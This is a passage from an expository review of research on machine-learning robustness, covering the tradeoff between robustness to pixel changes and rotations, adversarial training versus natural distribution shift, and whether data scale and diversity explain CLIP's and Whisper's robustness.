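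The networks were also less protected against mixtures of the two changes. Tramèr and Boneh let the attacker combine the changes within a shared limit, for example by using half the permitted rotation and half the permitted pixel change. Accuracy fell from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10. A developer who trains and tests against each change separately would overestimate how well the network handles both together.

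Protection can also seem to carry over when the test is weak. Tramèr and Boneh trained an MNIST network against small changes to every pixel, then attacked it with larger changes to fewer pixels. Attacks that followed the gradient mostly failed, which suggested that the network was robust to these changes too, but attacks that used only the network's predictions succeeded. The network's first layer had learned to output zero for pixel values below a threshold. Slightly changing one of these values didn't affect the loss, so the gradient couldn't guide the attack, but a larger change could still cause an error.

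This problem, called gradient masking, also affected MNIST networks trained against three kinds of pixel change at once. They seemed robust to all three, but their accuracy was only about 50% once the tests included attacks that don't use gradients.

### Why robustness to one change can cost robustness to the other

Tramèr and Boneh explain the conflict with a variant of the simple model by Tsipras and colleagues. An input again has one strong number and many weak ones, say 10,000, each barely related to the label y. The strong number now has a mean of y and a standard deviation of 0.5. The numbers form a picture, and a rotation or shift can move the strong number to any of N positions. If the picture can shift by up to three pixels in each direction, N is 49.

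One rule classifies the picture by the sign at the strong number's usual position. It is right about 98% of the time, and changing every number by 0.04 hardly affects it. But shifting the picture puts a weak number there instead, and an attacker with 49 positions to choose from can almost always find a weak number with the wrong sign.

A model that averages all the numbers in the picture is also right about 98% of the time, and rearranging the numbers doesn't change the average. But changing every number by 0.04 lowers its accuracy to about 2%, as it does for the original model.

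A classifier can't solve this by searching for the strong number, because many weak ones have similar values. Tramèr and Boneh prove that for every classifier,

(error under pixel changes + error under rotations and shifts) / 2 ≥ 1/2 − O(1/√N)

where O(1/√N) is a term that shrinks at least as fast as a multiple of 1/√N. As the number of positions grows, no classifier can do much better on average than guessing.

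Real images are much less restrictive than the setting of the proof, since the combined network reached 83.8% on MNIST. The proof shows how a conflict can arise, but it doesn't establish how large the conflict is in practice.

Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Can we have it all?*, prove a similar result for random rotations, which are closer to everyday use than the worst ones. In their model, the strong number sits at the centre, so rotation doesn't move it. It matches the label with probability p. The weak numbers follow a fixed pattern of signs, which rotation rearranges. If a classifier's accuracy under small pixel changes is R, its accuracy S under rotations satisfies

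S ≤ (p / (1 − p)) × (1 − R)

For example, if p is 70% and R is 65%, S can be at most 82%. Only the weak numbers can raise accuracy above p, and small pixel changes can reverse what they indicate.

The formula allows good results under both changes, however. A classifier that uses only the strong number has an accuracy of p under either change, so if p were 95%, the conflict would affect only the last few percentage points. The accuracy lost on real pictures therefore depends on how much useful information neither change disturbs.

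Exact invariance can also make a classifier easier to fool. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) analyses linear classifiers. If a cyclic shift must never change the weighted total of the pixels, all the weights have to be equal, so the classifier can use only the picture's average brightness.

Making a classifier ignore shifts in an image's position can make it more vulnerable to small changes in pixel values. Suppose a picture has 1,024 pixels, all 0 except one, which is +1 in one category and −1 in the other. If that pixel is always in the same place, a classifier can read it directly, and an attacker has to change it by at least 1 to cause an error. A shift-invariant linear classifier instead adds up all the pixels and gets +1 or −1. Changing each pixel by just 0.001 in the wrong direction reverses the sign of this total. Singla and colleagues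 show that neural networks draw similar boundaries in some simple cases. Networks for real photographs can use more complicated features, so the effect may be smaller for them.

### Combining both kinds of training

Kamath and colleagues also tried several ways of training one network against both changes. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 for pixel changes of up to 8 brightness levels out of 255 and random rotations of up to 180 degrees.

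| Training | Pixel changes | Random rotations | Unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1% | 34.0% | 92.9% |
| Rotations | 0.0% | 83.8% | 85.0% |
| Pixel changes | 44.9% | 33.1% | 80.1% |
| Pixel changes, then rotations | 0.0% | 84.0% | 85.5% |
| Rotations, then pixel changes | 45.8% | 33.2% | 81.0% |
| Both together | 32.8% | 53.7% | 54.6% |
| Rotations, then both with rising difficulty | 37.2% | 63.0% | 66.6% |

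Training the network on one kind of change and then on another erased the robustness it had gained to the first. Training on both together preserved some robustness to each, but the network misclassified almost half of the unaltered pictures.

Raising the difficulty gradually gave a better balance. The researchers first trained the network on rotations. They then rotated each picture randomly and searched for a harmful pixel change. They began with rotations of up to 120 degrees and pixel changes of up to 2 brightness levels, and increased these limits in steps to 180 degrees and 8 levels. Some of the gain came from the initial rotation stage. When they followed this stage with full-strength training on both changes, accuracy was 35.9% under pixel changes, 59.0% under rotations and 60.3% on unaltered pictures.

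Training against pixel changes alone had little effect on accuracy under random rotations, which was 33.1%, compared with 34.0% without that training. But Kamath and colleagues report that stability, the share of pictures that keep their label after a rotation, fell as they trained against larger pixel changes. Conversely, training on wider rotations moved the boundaries between categories closer to the pictures, so smaller pixel changes could cause errors.

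### From altered pictures to new photographs

In tests by Taori and colleagues, robustness to altered pictures rarely carried over to new photographs. Among models with special training or extra data, the correlation between effective robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was 0.24, so the first accounted for about 6% of the variation in the second. For adversarial pixel changes, the correlation was −0.05, which accounted for less than 1% of the variation. Results on the other natural shifts were similar.

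Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 varied little between accurate models, so random error may have made these correlations weaker than the true relationship. But the small variation also means that none of the methods produced a large gain on these photographs.

Adversarially trained models had higher effective robustness on two video sets, which score a model only on its worst frame in each short stretch of video. Their effective robustness averaged 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust, probably because neighbouring frames differ by small changes to many pixels, similar to the changes used in training.

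However, these models were often less accurate on the worst frames than models without the special training. For the ResNet-50 networks, adversarial training lowered accuracy by an average of 8.5 points on the first set and 0.7 on the second. The two results are compatible because adversarial training also lowers standard accuracy.

Suppose an ordinary network is right on the worst frame in 50% of stretches. Adversarial training lowers this to 41.5%, but an ordinary network with the same reduced standard accuracy would score only 34.8%. The adversarially trained network's effective robustness is +6.7 points, while its relative robustness is −8.5 points. It loses less accuracy when the frame changes but makes more mistakes overall, so a user would be better off with the first network.

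Artworks are a clearer exception. On ImageNet-R, a network trained with two augmentation methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, had an effective robustness of 11.2 points. An adversarially trained network with an added step to remove noise from its features had 22.7 points. It was also 5.7 points more accurate than the network it was based on, so it was an improvement for users. Because the added step changed the network's design as well as its training, adversarial training may not explain all of the gain.

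Taori and colleagues also cite a text study in which Belinkov and Bisk compared artificial and natural substitutions of single words. Robustness to one kind gave only limited robustness to the other.

### Why matched pairs and correlations disagree

*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) compared 326 image classifiers and found no statistically significant correlation between robustness to adversarial pixel changes and robustness to corruptions. It also found none between adversarial robustness and out-of-domain robustness, which it measured on artworks, sketches, outlines, silhouettes and pictures redrawn with other textures. But when it compared 11 adversarially trained models with ordinary versions of the same models, the adversarially trained ones had a slightly higher out-of-domain score.

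| Average over 11 pairs | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary photographs | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Adversarial robustness | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| Corruption robustness | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Out-of-domain robustness | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Share of shape answers | 0.29 | 0.72 |

Each of the three robustness scores is a model's accuracy on altered or unfamiliar pictures divided by its accuracy on ordinary photographs, so a model can raise its score just by doing worse on ordinary photographs. Multiplying the average score by the average accuracy on ordinary photographs gives a rough accuracy on the altered or unfamiliar pictures of 0.60 × 0.82, or 49%, for the ordinary models and 0.63 × 0.74, or 47%, for the adversarially trained ones. As with the video frames, the adversarially trained models lost a smaller share of their accuracy but were probably wrong slightly more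 often. With only 11 pairs of models, the increase in score from 0.60 to 0.63 was not statistically significant.

If the gain on the out-of-domain test sets is real, greater reliance on shape could explain it. Adversarial training raised the share of shape answers on cue-conflict pictures from 29% to 72%, and the out-of-domain sets mostly change or remove texture while keeping shape. Many of the corruptions also blur or hide shapes, which may be why corruption robustness didn't improve.

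*Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) also found a link between robustness and the use of shape. It compared 118 models on 106 tests, many of which measure how closely a model resembles human or animal vision. Average similarity to brain responses explained at most 13% of the variation in adversarial robustness, and average similarity to human behaviour explained even less. Tests of whether a model prefers shape to texture were among the strongest predictors. These are correlations too, so they don't show that teaching a model to use shape would make it resist adversarial changes.

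The missing correlation across all 326 models doesn't contradict a gain within pairs, because the models differ in many ways besides adversarial training. Hesse and colleagues' other comparisons show how these differences can cancel out:

| Change to the model | Adversarial robustness | Out-of-domain robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Long modern training procedure | 0.12 → 0.47 | 0.52 → 0.31 |
| Training with images and text | 0.18 → 0.10 | 0.56 → 1.00 |
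| Pretraining without labels, then full fine-tuning | 0.16 → 0.24 | 0.58 → 0.73 |

The first two changes moved the two scores in opposite directions, while the third raised both. In a collection with many models changed in the first two ways, the scores could show little correlation even if adversarial training helped every model a little. The matched pairs are therefore better evidence than the correlation for a developer deciding whether to use adversarial training.

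### When the training data contains a shortcut

Adversarial training can make a model rely either more or less on a shortcut. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, studied data with one feature that always indicates the label and a shortcut that usually does, such as a watery background in pictures of water birds. They trained a linear classifier and used it to alter the training data adversarially. They then trained a second classifier on the altered data and tested it on data in which the shortcut no longer predicted the label.

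Training with small adversarial changes to every input number usually made the classifier rely less on the shortcut when the shortcut matched the label only moderately often. When the shortcut almost always matched the label, this training reduced the reliance only if the two classes were easier to separate by the reliable feature than by the shortcut. Otherwise, it made the classifier rely on the shortcut more.

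A simplified calculation shows why. Let the label y be +1 or −1. The reliable feature has a mean of ay, and the clue has a mean of by when it matches the label and −by when it doesn't. If the clue matches with probability q, the average of the label times each feature is

reliable feature: a

clue: (2q − 1)b

An adversarial change of size ε against the label lowers both features' averages by ε. The smaller average falls by a larger fraction, so a classifier trained on the altered data tends to give that feature less weight.

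Suppose ε is 0.3. If a and b are both 1 and q is 75%, the reliable feature's average falls from 1 to 0.7, a loss of 30%, while the clue's falls from 0.5 to 0.2, a loss of 60%. But if b is 2 and q is 95%, the clue's average falls from 1.8 to 1.5. That 17% loss is smaller than the reliable feature's 30%, so the classifier shifts towards the clue.

Wang and colleagues got similar results with standard adversarial training, which updates the alterations at every step. But their experiments used artificial data whose features follow normal distributions. In real pictures, nobody knows in advance how easily a network can separate each feature, so the result explains why transfer can go either way but doesn't let us predict which way it will go for a particular network.

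### Differences between groups

Adversarial training may also make a model's performance less even across groups. In the 11 pairs that Hesse and colleagues tested, it lowered a score for how evenly a model performs across ImageNet's categories from 0.80 to 0.78. The difference was small, and the score compares categories of objects, not groups of people.

For speech, the evidence is weaker still. In ACES, Parekh writes that adversarial training can worsen differences between demographic groups, but cites a general paper on fairness and robustness whose title doesn't mention speech. Parekh's experiment attacked an already trained recogniser and didn't train one on the attacks. Speakers with high error rates lost the most accuracy, so training against such attacks might help them more than others. It could also favour the accents that dominate the training data. To find out, researchers would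 have to train the same recogniser with and without adversarial examples and compare the word error rate for each accent.

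## Does larger and more varied training data remove the brittleness?

Larger and more varied training data greatly reduces some kinds of brittleness but doesn't remove it. It helps most with conditions that appear in the data, less with related conditions, and hardly at all with some that are absent. The best-known examples are OpenAI's CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, and Whisper, trained on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio. Both lose much less accuracy on new kinds of data than earlier models that do equally well on standard tests.

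### CLIP on new photographs

CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text. Training makes the features of an image similar to those of its caption and different from those of other captions. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with a phrase for each category, such as "a photo of a banana", and picks the closest match. It can therefore classify ImageNet photographs without training on ImageNet.

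*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) tested CLIP on seven natural shifts, including ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white drawings. Across the seven, a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet made five times as many errors as on ImageNet itself. CLIP reduced the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift by up to 75%. It therefore had high effective robustness, which means it was more accurate on shifted data than its standard accuracy would predict. Taori and colleagues had already found that training on larger, more varied datasets sometimes helped with natural shifts when other methods didn't.

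Most of this effective robustness disappeared when the researchers adapted CLIP to ImageNet. They trained a linear classifier on its unchanged features, using ImageNet's labelled photographs. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, while average accuracy over the seven shifts fell slightly, so effective robustness fell mainly because ImageNet accuracy had risen. Accuracy also rose on ImageNetV2, which closely copies ImageNet's collection procedure, but fell by 3.8 points on ObjectNet and 4.7 on ImageNet-R. The gain on ImageNet seems to come from something specific to how its makers collected photographs, though the researchers couldn't say what.

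### Captions, training method or data?

CLIP differs from an ordinary ImageNet classifier in several ways. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes of its robustness: the size of the training set, its content, the captions, the phrases used for classification, and the contrastive training method.

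To isolate the effect of captions, researchers recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 of ImageNet's training photographs. They trained one network on the photographs and text, as CLIP is trained, and another on the same photographs with ordinary category labels. Accuracy on standard test images predicted accuracy on shifted ones in roughly the same way for both networks, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP.

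They then tried to reproduce CLIP's robustness with almost no language, using YFCC-15M, a collection of 15 million captioned Flickr images. They first trained a network on the images alone, then trained it as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million images whose text named exactly one ImageNet category. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on the whole collection. The two models had similar effective robustness, and both had more than models trained on ImageNet.

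The other candidates explained little of the robustness. Contrastive training on ImageNet alone gave little or no effective robustness. Some phrases raised effective robustness, but only by lowering standard accuracy. Dataset size alone can't explain the robustness either, because more data of the same kind mostly moves a model along the line relating standard accuracy to accuracy on shifted data, not above it.

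Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes from more diverse training data. Their experiments show that the content of the data matters, but ImageNet and YFCC-15M differ in many ways, so variety may not be the only cause. The result also depends on using ImageNet as the standard test. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) cites a comparison that also used YFCC-15M as the standard, and by that measure no model, including the CLIP models, was significantly more robust than the others. One reason may be that ImageNet photographs resemble an ImageNet classifier's training data but not CLIP's, so CLIP's standard accuracy is lower and its accuracy on other data looks better than expected.

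### Whisper on new recordings

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) compared Whisper with a wav2vec 2.0 model trained on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. Both had a word error rate of 2.7% on LibriSpeech's standard test, but their error rates differed widely on other recordings. Whisper had not trained on any of these datasets.

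| Test recordings | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, standard test | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| LibriSpeech, harder test | 6.2% | 5.2% |
| Common Voice (volunteers reading aloud) | 29.9% | 9.0% |
| Switchboard (telephone conversations) | 28.3% | 13.8% |
| CORAAL (African American speakers) | 35.6% | 16.2% |
| CHiME6 (dinner parties) | 65.8% | 25.5% |
| Average of all 13 tests except the first | 29.3% | 12.8% |

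Across the 13 tests, Whisper made on average 55.2% fewer errors. Its size doesn't explain this, because even the smallest Whisper, with 39 million parameters, did about as well on the other datasets as the best LibriSpeech-trained model, despite a WER of 6.7% on LibriSpeech. Many of the LibriSpeech-trained models made fewer errors than Whisper when background noise was faint, but Whisper made the fewest in loud pub noise.

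The comparison may favour Whisper somewhat. The wav2vec model spells out characters without a language model, so some of its errors may be misspellings. Before scoring, the researchers standardised spelling and punctuation in both models' output, using rules they had developed by inspecting Whisper's. They warn that these rules may suit Whisper's style. Neither problem is likely to explain a threefold difference on Common Voice.

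Whisper more than halved the word error rate on CORAAL, a collection of African American speech, but its error rate there was still six times its rate on audiobooks. CORAAL has no matching white speakers, so this result can't show whether the gap between the groups narrowed. Metzger and colleagues still found large accent gaps in later recognisers.

Adding data brought smaller and smaller gains in English. Radford and colleagues trained medium-sized Whisper models on random subsets of the collection. The average word error rate on English fell from 30.5% with 3,405 hours to 14.4% with 13,621 hours and 10.9% with 54,486 hours. Using all 681,070 hours lowered it only to 9.9%. The model may have been too small, or not trained for long enough, to benefit from all the data. Or there may have been little room left for improvement, since professional transcribers made only slightly fewer errors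 than the largest Whisper on 25 varied recordings.

### Had the models already met the test conditions?

Drawings are new to an ImageNet classifier but not to CLIP, because CLIP was trained on images from the web, which include many drawings. CLIP may therefore do well because its training data covers more of the test conditions, or because varied data taught it features that also work in new conditions. Under a change absent from CLIP's training data, CLIP should do no better than a comparable ImageNet classifier if coverage is the whole explanation, but should keep much of its lead if it has learned more general features.

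CLIP's developers searched its training data for copies of images from 35 test sets. On average, they found copies of 3.2% of the images in a set, and they estimated that these raised accuracy by at most 0.6 points on any set. But the search counted only near-identical images, not other images of the same kind. They also found that the training data contained almost no images resembling the handwritten digits of MNIST. CLIP classified 88% of those digits correctly, far above the 10% expected from guessing but below a simple linear classifier trained on the raw pixels of such digits. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* calls it "a naive assumption" that a large and varied dataset will make all new data familiar.

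Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, removed similar images as well as copies. They started with 200 million captioned web images from a collection called LAION and added ImageNet's training photographs. They measured the similarity s of two images by comparing their features in an existing CLIP model. For each test image t, they removed every web image x for which

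s(t, x) > max s(t, z), taken over all ImageNet training images z

Removing 8.3 million images from the web data left nothing closer to the ImageNet-Sketch test images than what ImageNet already contained. A CLIP model trained on the remaining data scored 44.8% on the sketches, compared with 50.2% for one trained on the full data. An ImageNet classifier with the same accuracy on the standard ImageNet test would score about 14% on the sketches, so CLIP kept about 31 points of its 36-point lead.

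This seems to favour general features, but the procedure left many drawings in the training data. It would remove a sketch of a dog that resembled a test image, for example, but might keep sketches of other animals. A follow-up paper, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), found that drawings, paintings and other renditions still made up at least 6.4% of the reduced collection, or more than 10 million images.

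They therefore trained a classifier to separate photographs from renditions and used it to build a collection of 57 million images that were almost all photographs. The table compares a CLIP model trained on this collection with two others trained on equally large collections. The researchers also removed misplaced images from the test sets, such as photographs in a set of drawings.

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
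|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

When CLIP was trained without renditions such as drawings, it lost more than half of its accuracy on them, so much of its success on drawings comes from having similar images in its training data. The loss was about the same with 4 million training images as with 57 million, so adding more photographs is unlikely to remove it. But the model trained only on photographs was as robust on ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and ImageNetV2 as models trained on the full mixture of images. Varied photographs are therefore enough to make CLIP robust to other photographs, although the web photographs may also cover the conditions in these test sets better than ImageNet does.

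Training on other image styles can partly make up for a missing one. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models on photographs and images in different artistic styles, keeping the training sets similar in size, and then tested the models on sketches.

| Training images | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Mostly photographs | 19.5% |
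| Photographs and four other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same, with sketches of some other categories in the test | 28.1% |
| The same, with sketches of categories outside the test | 36.9% |
| All styles, with sketches of the tested categories | 44.3% |

Training on the four other styles, which included clip art and paintings, closed about 43% of the gap between the first row and the last. Variety therefore teaches features that work on an unseen style, but examples of that style help more. A few examples can also mislead the model. In the third row, it had seen sketches of some of the categories it could choose from, but not of the categories it was tested on. It may have learned the shortcut of assigning every sketch to a category it had seen sketched.

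Models trained on all the other styles still failed on Quickdraw, a set of very simple line drawings. Kempf and colleagues found that the models processed these drawings with few of the features they used for other styles. Varied training data seems to help with a new condition only if that condition has enough in common with the ones in the data.

### Six distortions that the web lacks

In *LAION-C* (2025), Li, Klein and colleagues argue that most of the corruptions in ImageNet-C are no longer new to models trained on web images. They searched LAION for the names of these corruptions and easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather and compression. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore show only that a model has seen such pictures before, so they wanted a test that would be new even to these models.

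They designed six artificial distortions, each at five strengths:

- **Mosaic:** small photographs replace the tiles of a grid, each matching the average colour of its tile.
- **Vertical lines:** short, bent vertical strokes redraw the picture.
- **Glitch:** parts of the picture move sideways and its colours no longer line up.
- **Checkerboard:** alternate squares become lighter and darker.
- **Shapes:** up to 1,000 circles, stars and other figures cover the picture.
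- **Stickers:** up to 1,200 small patches from other photographs cover the picture.

The test has 131,040 images in 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat and chair, so guessing would score about 6%. Nineteen people took part in a laboratory, where they saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to choose a category. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five strengths. EVA, a large vision transformer, had the best overall score.

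| Distortion | Best person | Average person | EVA | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 58.0% | 50.8% | 48.8% | 42.8% | 34.9% | 28.0% |
| Vertical lines | 55.3% | 43.6% | 53.6% | 45.4% | 37.0% | 18.8% |
| Glitch | 78.7% | 71.0% | 70.8% | 65.1% | 46.2% | 20.8% |
| Checkerboard | 63.4% | 53.1% | 97.2% | 80.1% | 84.4% | 23.4% |
| Shapes | 40.4% | 34.3% | 81.0% | 54.2% | 60.9% | 21.2% |
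| Stickers | 35.7% | 29.1% | 53.4% | 36.5% | 38.1% | 7.0% |
| Average of all six | 55.2% | 47.0% | 67.5% | 54.1% | 50.2% | 19.9% |

EVA beat the best people overall, and GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, came close to their score. Each person saw only two of the distortions, so the "best person" column combines scores from several people. The best people led on mosaics and were about level with the best models on glitches and vertical lines. The models' advantage came from the other three distortions.

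These results are evidence that web-trained models can do well on distortions they have not seen. However, the stickers and shapes covered more than 90% of the object at the highest strength, and Li and colleagues suggest that the models used the remaining background. They also suggest that some models benefited from being trained to fill in hidden parts of images. The covering distortions may therefore have been less new to these models than they seem. People and models also tended to make mistakes on different images.

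The amount of data alone doesn't explain the ranking. A medium-sized vision transformer first trained on LAION's two billion captioned images scored 36.4%, while one trained on the about 14 million photographs in the full ImageNet collection scored 47.1%. The second model also divided images into smaller patches, which may have helped.

Training on distorted pictures still made a large difference. Li and colleagues started with another large web-trained model, which was right 99.8% of the time on undistorted pictures but averaged 57% on pictures with the same six distortions. After they trained it on ImageNet photographs with those distortions, its average accuracy rose to 88%, so the distorted pictures contained much more usable information than the model had been able to extract.

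People also struggle with the distortions in this test, so a model that fails it isn't necessarily brittle. A model could also do better than people on mosaics and stickers and still make mistakes after a change that people hardly notice.

### Does scale help with rare conditions?

A large dataset can contain a condition and still have too few examples of it. Across the languages that Whisper learned, Radford and colleagues found that the WER halved for every 16-fold increase in a language's training data. With D as the hours of training data, this means

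WER ∝ D^(−1/4)

A language with a hundredth of another's training data would therefore have a word error rate (WER) about 3.2 times as high. Madden and colleagues found a similar exponent, −0.269, for Jamaican Patois songs. The rule describes an average, and Korean, Telugu and other languages unlike those that dominate the data often did worse than it predicts.

Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, tested whether a larger dataset alone helps with rare kinds of images. They trained models similar to CLIP on 10 billion and 100 billion captioned images. Each model processed 100 billion examples in total, so training on the smaller collection repeated each image about ten times. For the largest model, the bigger collection raised ImageNet accuracy only from 74.4% to 75.1%. Accuracy rose more, from 40.9% to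 46.3%, on identifying where photographs of household items came from.

Wang and colleagues conclude that very large collections help with culturally diverse images. The large gain was in guessing where a photograph came from, while accuracy at recognising household items rose only from 51.4% to 52.6%. Raising each of seven rare languages to 1% of the data, from between 0.001% and 0.267%, also improved results in those languages considerably, with little effect on common ones.

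Scale helps even less when captions leave out the information a model needs. People rarely mention what isn't in a picture or exactly where everything is. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) tested 32 OpenCLIP models on counting, negation, and relations in space and time. Accuracy improved so slowly with more data and larger models that reaching human level would take an impractical amount of computation. This projection covers only OpenCLIP models trained on ordinary web captions, and captions written to include these details could change the trend.

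Some failures have little to do with missing examples. In Shifman and Weiss's tests, one-pixel shifts changed OpenCLIP's labels about as often as they changed ResNet-50's, even though OpenCLIP was trained on far more data.
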